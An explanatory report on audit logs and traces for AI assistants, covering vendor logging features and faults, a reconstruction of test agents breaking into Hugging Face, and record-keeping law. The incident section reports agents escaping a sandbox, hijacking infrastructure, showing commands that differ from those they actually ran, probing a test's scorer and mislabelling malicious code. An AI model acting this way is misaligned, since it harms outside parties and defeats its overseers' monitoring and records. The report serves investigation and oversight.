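Anthropic's audit-log export lists events from the past 180 days. According to Anthropic, it identifies a chat by a code and leaves out the title and text, so it could show that the buyer started a chat on 9 June but not that the chat was about castings. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes a broader service that gives Enterprise customers the events, the text of chats and the files in them.

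A company has to switch on the Compliance API. Anthropic advises doing so before staff get access, because some records start only when the API is switched on and can't be filled in later. These include events and the transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines.

Anthropic keeps the events for six years, but it keeps chats indefinitely unless the company sets a limit, which can be as short as 30 days and applies to the whole organisation. With a 30-day limit, the manufacturer could still have proved in August that the buyer used Claude in June, but the draft would be gone. Anthropic's guide suggests that companies copy any records they must keep into their own archive before they are deleted.

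Session transcripts cover work in Anthropic's agent products and in its add-ins for programs such as Word and Outlook. They contain prompts, answers, tool calls, the text that tools returned, and the name of the model behind each answer. For the castings letter, the returned text would be more useful than a version number because it is what Claude read. By default, the service cuts each tool result after 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,600 English words, so a payment clause on the ninth page would be missing unless the investigator asked for the maximum of about a megabyte. If Claude received the contract as a PDF, the transcript contains only a placeholder.

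Transcripts also omit the standing instructions, the model's reasoning and the details of any citations. The records may not identify the user either. When Claude runs a scheduled task in the cloud, the session belongs to an agent instead of a person. A separate field identifies whoever started the run, but it may be empty for sessions that begin with a mention in Slack. No field gives the scheduled task's name, so a company with twenty such tasks would have to work out from the transcript which one had run.

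The transcripts exclude Claude Code sessions that run through an API key, through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or on Anthropic's own cloud machines. They also exclude sessions on employees' machines that are covered by an agreement to store nothing.

None of these exports would help with the assistant in the original castings case, because a software firm built it on a model provider's API. According to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*, the Compliance API records logins and changes to settings for customers who build on its API, but not exchanges with the model. Enkrypt AI describes the same exclusion for applications built on OpenAI's API. The manufacturer would have to get the records from the software firm.

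### Telemetry from coding agents

Claude Code can send telemetry to a company in OpenTelemetry's format, and the company can keep the data for as long as it likes. This export is off until an administrator or developer configures it. Each prompt then gets an identifier that, like a trace identifier, also appears on the model and tool calls that follow.

By default, the telemetry includes the length of a prompt but not its text, and it omits answers and file contents. Separate settings add each of these, with limits on length. Cowork now leaves text out by default too, but some older versions sent it unless the company had turned this off. Prompts may therefore be missing from two employees' computers for different reasons, depending on the version installed.

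When someone uses Claude Code with a Claude login, each event includes their email address. If it runs through an API key or another company's cloud, the only identifiers are an installation code and a session code, and the company using Claude Code has to add the person's identity itself.

Claude Code comes closer than the office assistants to linking outputs to their outcomes. When it saves a change to the version-control system with its own command tool, the telemetry can include the change's identifier. An engineer can use this to find the exact code, its reviews and any later reversal. The telemetry includes the identifier only if the company has switched on detailed tool records and Claude Code saves the change itself, rather than a programmer saving it by hand.

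The telemetry also records whether an edit was accepted or rejected, with a source field for what made the decision, which can be the user, a configuration setting or an automatic script. Counting accepted edits without using this field would overstate how much people checked.

Claude Code has an optional test feature that connects a customer's trace to Anthropic's. Claude Code sends its trace identifier to Anthropic and records the identifier that comes back, but it doesn't send its identifier to other model providers. Enkrypt AI reports that prompts, answers and tool calls from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appear in the ChatGPT compliance logs.

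### The products compared

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | ChatGPT Enterprise compliance records | Claude Enterprise Compliance API | Claude Code telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Named user | Workspace user | User identifier and email; sometimes missing for agents' sessions | Email with a Claude login; otherwise an installation code |
| Task | Application, open item and thread | Conversation | Chat, project or session | Prompt identifier; code repository if switched on |
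| Content | Names and labels of accessed items; text elsewhere | Conversation text and uploaded files | Text of chats, files and sessions, with omissions | Off by default |
| Document version | No field | Copy of an uploaded file | Copy of an uploaded file; in sessions, the text as Claude read it, up to a limit | Identifier of a saved code change, if switched on |
| Outcome | Items Copilot created or changed | None after the conversation | Claude's tool calls | Accepted edits and saved code changes |
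| Retention | Depends on the company's audit plan | Log: 30 days | Events: six years; chats: the company's choice; local sessions: six years by default | The company's choice |
| Access | Included in Audit (Standard) | Enterprise or Edu plan | Enterprise plan for text | Company must set up its own storage |

None of these products has a field for a ticket number or for what the recipient of a letter did. Buyers may not notice, because the usual checklists omit these facts too. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, recommends recording the user, model, time, input, reasoning, resources, output, further actions and whether each action succeeded. Even if a product recorded all of these, the manufacturer might still not know which version of the contract Copilot had read or why the deliveries stopped.

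### When the log contains nothing

Anthropic's documentation warns investigators against treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened. A request for a session transcript returns the same "not found" response whether the session never existed, belongs to an organisation the investigator can't access, ran under a no-storage agreement or has passed its deletion date. Within a transcript, the label "not captured" for a message "does not prove that no record was stored", because Anthropic also applies it to text it withholds under its own policies.

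A company can also create a gap in its own copy. New sessions take a few minutes to appear in Anthropic's list. If a download program requests only sessions since its last run, it can permanently miss one that Anthropic was still processing during that run. Anthropic recommends overlapping the download periods and removing duplicates.

Faults in the logging software are harder to anticipate. In 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of Pistachio, discovered that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log naming that file. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that he found the flaw by chance. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the discovery to 4 July and says that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August, and decided not to notify customers or list it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Korman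 then made the flaw public himself.

The database describes the fault as file access without any log entry, while Office 365 for IT Pros describes a log entry that lacked the file's name. The second description is more specific. An entry without a file name would still show an investigator that the user had consulted Copilot, but a search for the contract would miss it. After the fix, the site's author asked Copilot to summarise a document and found the file in the audit record. This was a single test on one company's account, and it did not cover records from before the fix.

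Customers who never heard of the fault had no reason to doubt those older records. If they had kept the text of the answers as well as the log, they could have found some of the affected records by comparing the two, since an answer that quotes a contract should not have an empty file list.

A second fault affected data loss prevention policies, which companies set to stop software from using protected information. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that, despite such policies, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. The problem was first detected on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft acknowledged it in a notice to administrators. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the fix was still reaching customers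 on 10 February. When the author tested Copilot afterwards, it found a confidential email but refused to disclose its contents.

The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says the fault led to privacy breaches, but the other reports don't establish that anyone read a colleague's mail. Copilot can access only what the signed-in user can open, so the clearest failure is that it processed text the company had told it to ignore.

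The fault is hard to trace because the audit record names a policy when the policy blocks or restricts access, but leaves that field empty both when a policy fails to run and when no policy applies. An administrator who counted blocked requests would have seen fewer, and could have mistaken the drop for good behaviour by staff. The Office 365 for IT Pros article reports that its writer learned only from a reader's comment that his own organisation was affected. A better search would look for items with a confidential label that Copilot was able to read, but none of the reports says whether the audit log recorded labels correctly during the fault.

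Logging can also fail again after a repair. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log certain administrators' changes to agents, including changes to sharing, authentication and logging itself. Microsoft rated the finding "important" and restored the missing records by 5 October. Datadog later found that two of the four affected event types were again missing from some logs, and the problem persisted in March 2026.

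A single test after installation would not have caught that relapse. Every week, a company that depends on these logs could use a test account to ask about a known file and change a harmless setting, then check that both events appear with the right names. This would catch a general failure within days but could miss a fault like Korman's, which affected only some requests.

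## Incidents reconstructed from records

A weekly test can show that a log works, but not whether it contains enough information to explain a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company had recorded part of the attack, but the two didn't connect their records until 20 July.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

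### Nine days from break-in to attribution

The main dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym agents that are exchanging messages through an internal software store. On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that someone has taken administrator control of the store. |
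| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt store. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI back to ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | The two companies find matching evidence. |
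| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its agents' involvement. |

Hugging Face made its disclosure five days into the nine-day period. OpenAI's next alert came three days later, and the match came one day after that. The match began when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. Hugging Face had also come across the same account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

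The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two attackers can steal the same password. The network name pointed much more directly to OpenAI. OpenAI's account doesn't include the date when Hugging Face found that name. If Hugging Face had it by 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data, one question could have saved three days.

Hugging Face could also have sent large AI companies a hash of each stolen credential with its notice of 16 July. OpenAI could then have hashed the credentials in its own records and looked for matches. It would probably have found some, since agents had posted Hugging Face production credentials on their message board on 11 July. A trace identifier would have been less useful because the agents reached Hugging Face through the services of other companies, and those companies had no reason to pass on an OpenAI identifier.

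In June, OpenAI's responders correctly identified both the test and the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the board's significance in early July. Better logs wouldn't have fixed this delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate in hindsight, and an alert doesn't guarantee action, since staff received one in June and let the test continue.

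### What each company had recorded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system four days before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI. Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from the agent's logs on a separate code sandbox the agent had used during the attack.

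The timeline refers to "the agent", although hundreds of agents took part. Agents that share stolen credentials and send their requests through the same outside services can look like one attacker to the victim. OpenAI had a similar problem inside its own network, where many test runs used the same credential for the software store until early July, so the credential on a request didn't identify the agent that had sent it.

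| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Transcripts of each agent's commands; alerts from its own network | About 17,600 recovered actions |
| Identity | The model and test run behind each transcript | Stolen credentials, an outside account, OpenAI's network name |
| Reasons | The agents' reasoning text and messages | Inference from the actions |
| Effects | What the agents received or reported | The state of its own servers, data and credentials |

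In effect, OpenAI held the user link and Hugging Face held the outcome link, so joining them required comparing both sides. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check the models' actions on both networks, according to a running notice from OpenAI (2026).

### Matching messages to agents

The most detailed reconstruction is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could request data and question OpenAI's researchers but couldn't search its systems themselves. OpenAI didn't pay them, though it supplied about $400,000 in computing credits.

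They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text. The copy had 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, and the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files once reassembled.

The agents signed many messages with names they had made up, such as "PHASEONE10841", so to identify the writer reliably, METR had to find the transcript action that posted the message. To test completeness, it drew 100 messages at random and had AI models search all the transcripts for their origin. The search found the exact action for 93. For another six, it found the agent, or an agent whose script had probably posted the message, but not the exact moment. It found no source for the remaining message.

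METR concludes that agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 supports roughly 95% or more, but not a much more precise figure. Studies in this field rarely measure the rate of missing links.

An earlier version of the test had exposed a gap in the transcripts OpenAI first supplied, about 285 that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tried to trace 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack but found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger check estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board's location, which produced the nearly complete set. The first search had failed because investigators had to know in advance what relevant activity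 looked like.

With these links, METR could name the agents behind particular steps. It attributes the first commands run on Hugging Face's servers, at around 16:00 UTC on 11 July, to an agent called JAN183411. OpenAI's timeline puts that step at 16:07. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because METR took some technical details from the two companies' timelines.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. An AI classifier produced the second figure and included agents that did clearly preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials, so it is not the number of agents that got into Hugging Face's systems.

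### Missing times and altered entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but, unlike an ordinary trace, no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing power. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had received the current time, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 11:00 at step 260, the method would place step 230 at 10:30. METR checked the estimates against exact times for 20 actions and found most of them quite accurate, but one slow step can shift all the estimates around it.

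Most transcripts also lacked some activity. When an agent's computing environment crashed and restarted, the recent part of its transcript could disappear while its messages stayed on the board. In two of the 100 sampled cases, METR could identify the writer even though its transcript was missing the part where it posted the message. METR estimates that its data captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

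At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls where the agent ran a different command from the one displayed. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR found no agent using the technique to hide a larger action, but acknowledges that a successful attempt might be undetectable in the transcript.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. These findings could both be true if the monitors use a different log, but neither report establishes that they do. A second record, made outside the environment the agent controlled, would have given investigators something to compare with the transcript, whereas a hash chain wouldn't have helped.

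OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access to the software store. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out.

### What the traces reveal about motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. One of its investigators, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping what it could do. OpenAI also describes the attack as a search for solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents mainly sought information about how the test's scoring software worked.

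METR had AI models label the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several labels:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning text | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
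| Exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two groups contain 97 and 89 agents, so most agents must have had both reasons. When the models had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR considers the two reasons hard to separate and didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

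The sequence of events supports METR's view better than the labels do. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer the test asked for. According to their reasoning text, they kept going because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it, but it might still look for a way to make the answer acceptable. Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from the agents' actions on its systems, where searching for solutions and searching for details of the scorer could look the same.

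Reasoning text still doesn't prove what caused an action, and METR had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to interpret most of it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't explicitly say that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but doesn't claim that it would have noticed a lie.

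Evidence about the conditions that produced the attack is stronger. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. Agents given these tasks were evidently much more likely to end up on the board, whatever reasons appeared in their reasoning text.

METR couldn't test this directly by rerunning the main model without the impossible tasks, because OpenAI had deactivated that model. OpenAI's later experiments found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This shows that the setting matters a great deal, but not whether the agents in July were looking for solutions or for the scorer.

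OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It could also remove non-public information from the published text. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argue that an inquiry on these terms shouldn't count as independent, especially since METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. METR acknowledges that concern for future cooperation influenced its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where noted. The record supports the critics on scope, but OpenAI did invite METR back twice and supply the transcripts that corrected OpenAI's first selection of data.

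### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The link to Hugging Face took nine days to establish, and the process began with a victim that had detected the attack and published a notice.

The first part of the delay, before OpenAI knew, lasted between 44 and 74 days, depending on the day in August. OpenAI might have shortened it by checking the addresses its agents contacted against a list of government sites each day, if its records included those connections. For the portal's operator, the most useful identifier would have been a network address or account name traceable to OpenAI, along with a contact there who could search for the agent's run.

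The second part lasted between 10 and 40 days and came after OpenAI knew. A better log might have helped OpenAI work out what the agent had done, but OpenAI could have sent a first notice with only the portal's name, the date and the time. The operator could then have started to search and preserve its own records, if it hadn't already deleted them.

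## What the law requires to be kept and to be limited

The law would partly determine whether the portal's operator still had its records in September, because it requires organisations to keep some records and delete others. Legislators wrote few of these rules with AI outputs in mind. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These normally include software that filters job applications, but not an assistant that drafts letters to suppliers. EU data-protection law applies to both kinds of software whenever their records identify a person.

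### What a high-risk system must log

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
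- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other uses, including hiring, Article 12 doesn't list the user, the prompt, the output or the model version.

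It also leaves open whether an output must be traceable to a document. Suppose a hiring assistant rejects applicants because it retrieved an outdated job description. A log that didn't identify the description would be little help in finding the risk, so a regulator could argue that the first purpose requires the log to identify it. The provider could reply that rejection rates and version numbers are enough to reveal a problem. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a non-binding guide for engineers, suggests logging each use of the model and giving training and reference datasets unique identifiers, but a dataset identifier wouldn't show which page influenced a sentence.

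Some researchers want much more than Article 12 expressly requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that would add approvals and protection against unnoticed changes, neither of which appears in Article 12. A company could therefore have a log that satisfies a narrow reading of the law and still be unable to find out who should have checked a rejection.

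### Keeping the logs and watching the system

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets this rule for providers, and Article 26 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) sets it for deployers. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data-protection law, to set a different period.

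The words "under their control" matter when several companies are involved. If a software firm builds a hiring assistant on another company's model, the software firm is the provider of the high-risk system and the employer is its deployer. The company that supplies only the model is neither, so the six-month rule doesn't cover its copy of the prompts. The articles don't make clear whether an employer controls a log that it can download from a vendor for only 30 days, so the safest course is to download it.

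Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The law firm Steptoe notes that employers must follow EU and national rules on informing workers when they give this notice. Workers who are told about a system may still not learn what its logs contain, which they would often want to know.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to monitor the system after sale by collecting and analysing relevant performance data throughout its life, including data from deployers, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. These duties could encourage providers to link outputs to their consequences, but the article doesn't require them to do this for each output.

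### Later dates and unfinished standards

In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

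| Rule or document | Date or status |
|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| European logging standard prEN 18229-1 | Open for comment since 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| International logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026; European publication planned for 14 June 2027 |
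| The Commission's template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |

The starting date for Article 72 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of some Annex I products. But the compliance checks under Article 72 cover requirements that don't apply to those products until 2028, so providers may have little to check before then.

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Smith reported in June that neither standard was final. The planned publication dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* would leave providers of hiring systems about six months to adapt.

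The monitoring template will arrive only three months before the December deadline. The earlier wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The amended article requires only guidance that includes a template, which *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* describes as voluntary.

### The Act applied to recruitment software

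*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn these duties into questions for developers. The team worked with compliance and software staff at a bank. Their example system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. It uses another company's language model at several of these stages. A recruiter makes the final decision.

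The resulting toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 questions on seven articles and an annex of the Act. The logging questions cover whether the developer records full text or only metadata, whether someone could reconstruct a chain of events, and whether the log shows what an outside model contributed. They also cover which details the developer stores about an event that suggests a risk, such as the input, model version, processing steps, time and user. Another question is whether the developer logs borderline cases, like an applicant who just missed the shortlist.

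Most of these questions correspond to links an investigator would need. If the software failed to extract a qualification from a CV, for example, a stored copy of the extracted text would reveal the mistake, while a log containing only the score wouldn't. But the questions come from the researchers and aren't regulatory requirements, and the researchers haven't yet tested the toolkit with companies that build such systems.

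Better logging also can't supply facts that the model company doesn't disclose. Punzi and colleagues note that the Act requires model companies to give software firms only general information about a model. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive more detailed documentation, including how the companies trained the model and why they made key design choices. The software firm must still prove that its whole system complies. The Act relies on contracts between the companies to close this gap, but Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office hasn't published the voluntary template terms meant to help them. A software firm should therefore negotiate access to version histories and incident records before it builds on a model, while it can still choose another supplier.

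### Limits on purpose, content and time

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, restricts many of the records that would help an investigator. It covers the castings trace because the trace shows what the buyer did. Replacing the buyer's name with a code (pseudonymisation) doesn't change this for a company that holds the list matching codes to names. The supplier's prices aren't personal data, though the contract may require the manufacturer to keep them confidential.

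Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes, limit the data to what those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than they require. The EU's Court of Justice applied these limits to technical work in *Digi* (2022). After a server fault, a Hungarian telecommunications company copied customer data into a test database and kept the copy for more than a year, until an ethical hacker gained access to it. The court accepted that testing and repairs could be compatible with the original purpose of the data, but ruled that a company may not keep such a copy longer than that work requires.

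A manufacturer that switches on full-text recording to fix its file search would have the same problem. Once the search works, the manufacturer can't keep the text merely because a dispute might arise. If it wants traces for disputes, it should define that purpose at the start, decide which tasks carry a realistic risk of a claim and set a separate deletion date for the traces of those tasks.

People can also ask what a log contains about them. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his account data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those searches. He wasn't automatically entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, because those employees had rights too. A job applicant could probably use the same right to learn when and why an employer's staff had looked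 at their file, but not necessarily which recruiter had looked.

The right to erasure can apply to copies as well as originals. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, copied information from the public insolvency register and kept it for three years, although the register deleted it after six months. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA couldn't keep the information longer than the register did, and that the people concerned could demand its erasure. An employer that deletes a CV from its recruitment system but leaves the full text in a trace store may have a similar problem.

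Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data from erasure if a company must process it under EU or national law, or needs it for legal claims. The first exemption should protect the logs that the AI Act requires. It is harder to apply to a full CV inside such a log, because Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't specify whether a log must include the document's text. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists joint guidelines by the Commission and the European Data Protection Board on how the two laws fit together, and it would be useful to cover this question there.

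### Monitoring employees

A trace of an assistant also records when its users started work, how often they asked for help and how much of its output they changed. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's messages and dismissed him for private use of a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life because the Romanian courts had failed to establish whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method. A general ban on private use of the assistant would therefore give the castings buyer poor notice that managers might read her prompts.

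In Germany, the elected works council has a right of co-determination over technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "intended" broadly, so the right covers any system capable of such monitoring. This almost certainly includes an assistant that stores prompts under employees' names. The employer needs the works council's agreement, or a decision by a conciliation committee, before introducing such a system.

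In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled that a works council had no right of co-determination over ChatGPT because the employer had no access to the data that the service recorded. The employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own accounts, and the works council had asked the court to stop this. A company that moves its staff to a traceable business account gains records of their use, which also gives the works council a say.

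The works council can't agree to unlimited recording either. In *K GmbH* (2024), a case about an employer's test of the personnel software Workday, the Court of Justice ruled that agreements with works councils must respect the GDPR's general principles. The employer had transferred more data than its works agreement allowed, including salaries and private addresses. In 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for his loss of control over the data. A recording system that collects too much usually does so for every employee, so an employer could face many such claims.

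### When a court stops deletion

A lawsuit can force a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, even data from people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that a user had asked it to delete or that a privacy law required it to delete.

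OpenAI told customers that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API use without a zero-data-retention agreement. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with such an agreement. A small company on a Team plan therefore had less protection than a large one on an Enterprise plan, even if both had put confidential contracts into the same model. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

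In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million stored conversations, after removing identifying details. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample and handing over only the conversations relevant to the publishers' works, but the district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Such a sample can show how often a model reproduces articles, but not who requested a particular letter.

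A deployer couldn't have used the preserved logs as a backup, because OpenAI held them separately for the lawsuit and only a small legal and security team could access them. If the castings letter had been written in June 2025, the model provider might still have had the prompt in August because of the order, but the manufacturer would have had no general right to search the logs for it.

### American rules for particular records

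The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 12, but some sectors have their own logging rules. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal law on health information, requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. This would cover an AI assistant that searches patients' records. The rule also requires organisations to keep certain security documentation for six years, but it isn't clear that this period applies to every entry in an access log.

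The Federal Records Act requires federal agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. He proposes a dossier for each AI system behind an administrative action, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Current law doesn't require such a dossier, and the dossier alone wouldn't show which public comment or file had influenced a particular decision.

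Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep hiring data from automated decision systems for four years. An international employer may therefore need different deletion dates for applicants in Los Angeles and Munich.

### The letter and the job applicant

Suppose the castings manufacturer is German. In 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply, it also uses a newly purchased hiring assistant that ranks applicants for a buyer's job. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission published draft guidance on classifying systems in May 2026, but recruitment is an easy case because the Act names the filtering of applications explicitly. The manufacturer's duties would look roughly like this:

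| | Letter to the castings supplier | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Must keep | The sent letter and the supplier's business letters, for six years under German commercial law | The hiring assistant's automatic logs under the manufacturer's control, for at least six months |
| May keep | The request, list of files, draft and model version, while a dispute over the letter is realistic | The extracted CV text, job description and full prompt, while the applicant could still bring a claim |
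| Must delete | Personal data in traces that no longer serve a stated purpose, such as old requests for routine notes | The CV and its copies in logs after that period, unless a claim or another legal ground justifies keeping them |

The law requires the manufacturer to keep the letter but not the records that would explain it. The AI Act doesn't require it to keep the draft, the search or the record that the old contract was in the model's input. The manufacturer may keep these records if it has a good reason and has settled the matter with its works council. Keeping the records of letters to outsiders for a few months would have covered the ten weeks before the supplier's claim. Once the claim arrived, the manufacturer could suspend deletion of that letter's records, because the GDPR allows it to keep data it needs for its defence. In an American lawsuit, it would normally have to suspend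 deletion as soon as it could reasonably expect the case.

Under German equal-treatment law, a rejected applicant generally has two months to claim compensation from the employer and another three months to sue. The manufacturer could keep the full text for six months, which covers both periods, and then delete it if no claim has arrived. It could keep the score, times and model version for longer if the system's purpose justified it, but without the text, those fields might not explain the rejection.

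The manufacturer should also be careful about new uses for its purchasing traces. If it fed them into an AI system that rated its buyers' performance, that system would normally be high-risk, because the AI Act's list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The manufacturer would then have to inform the buyers, keep the rating system's logs and justify using the traces for a purpose unrelated to explaining a letter.
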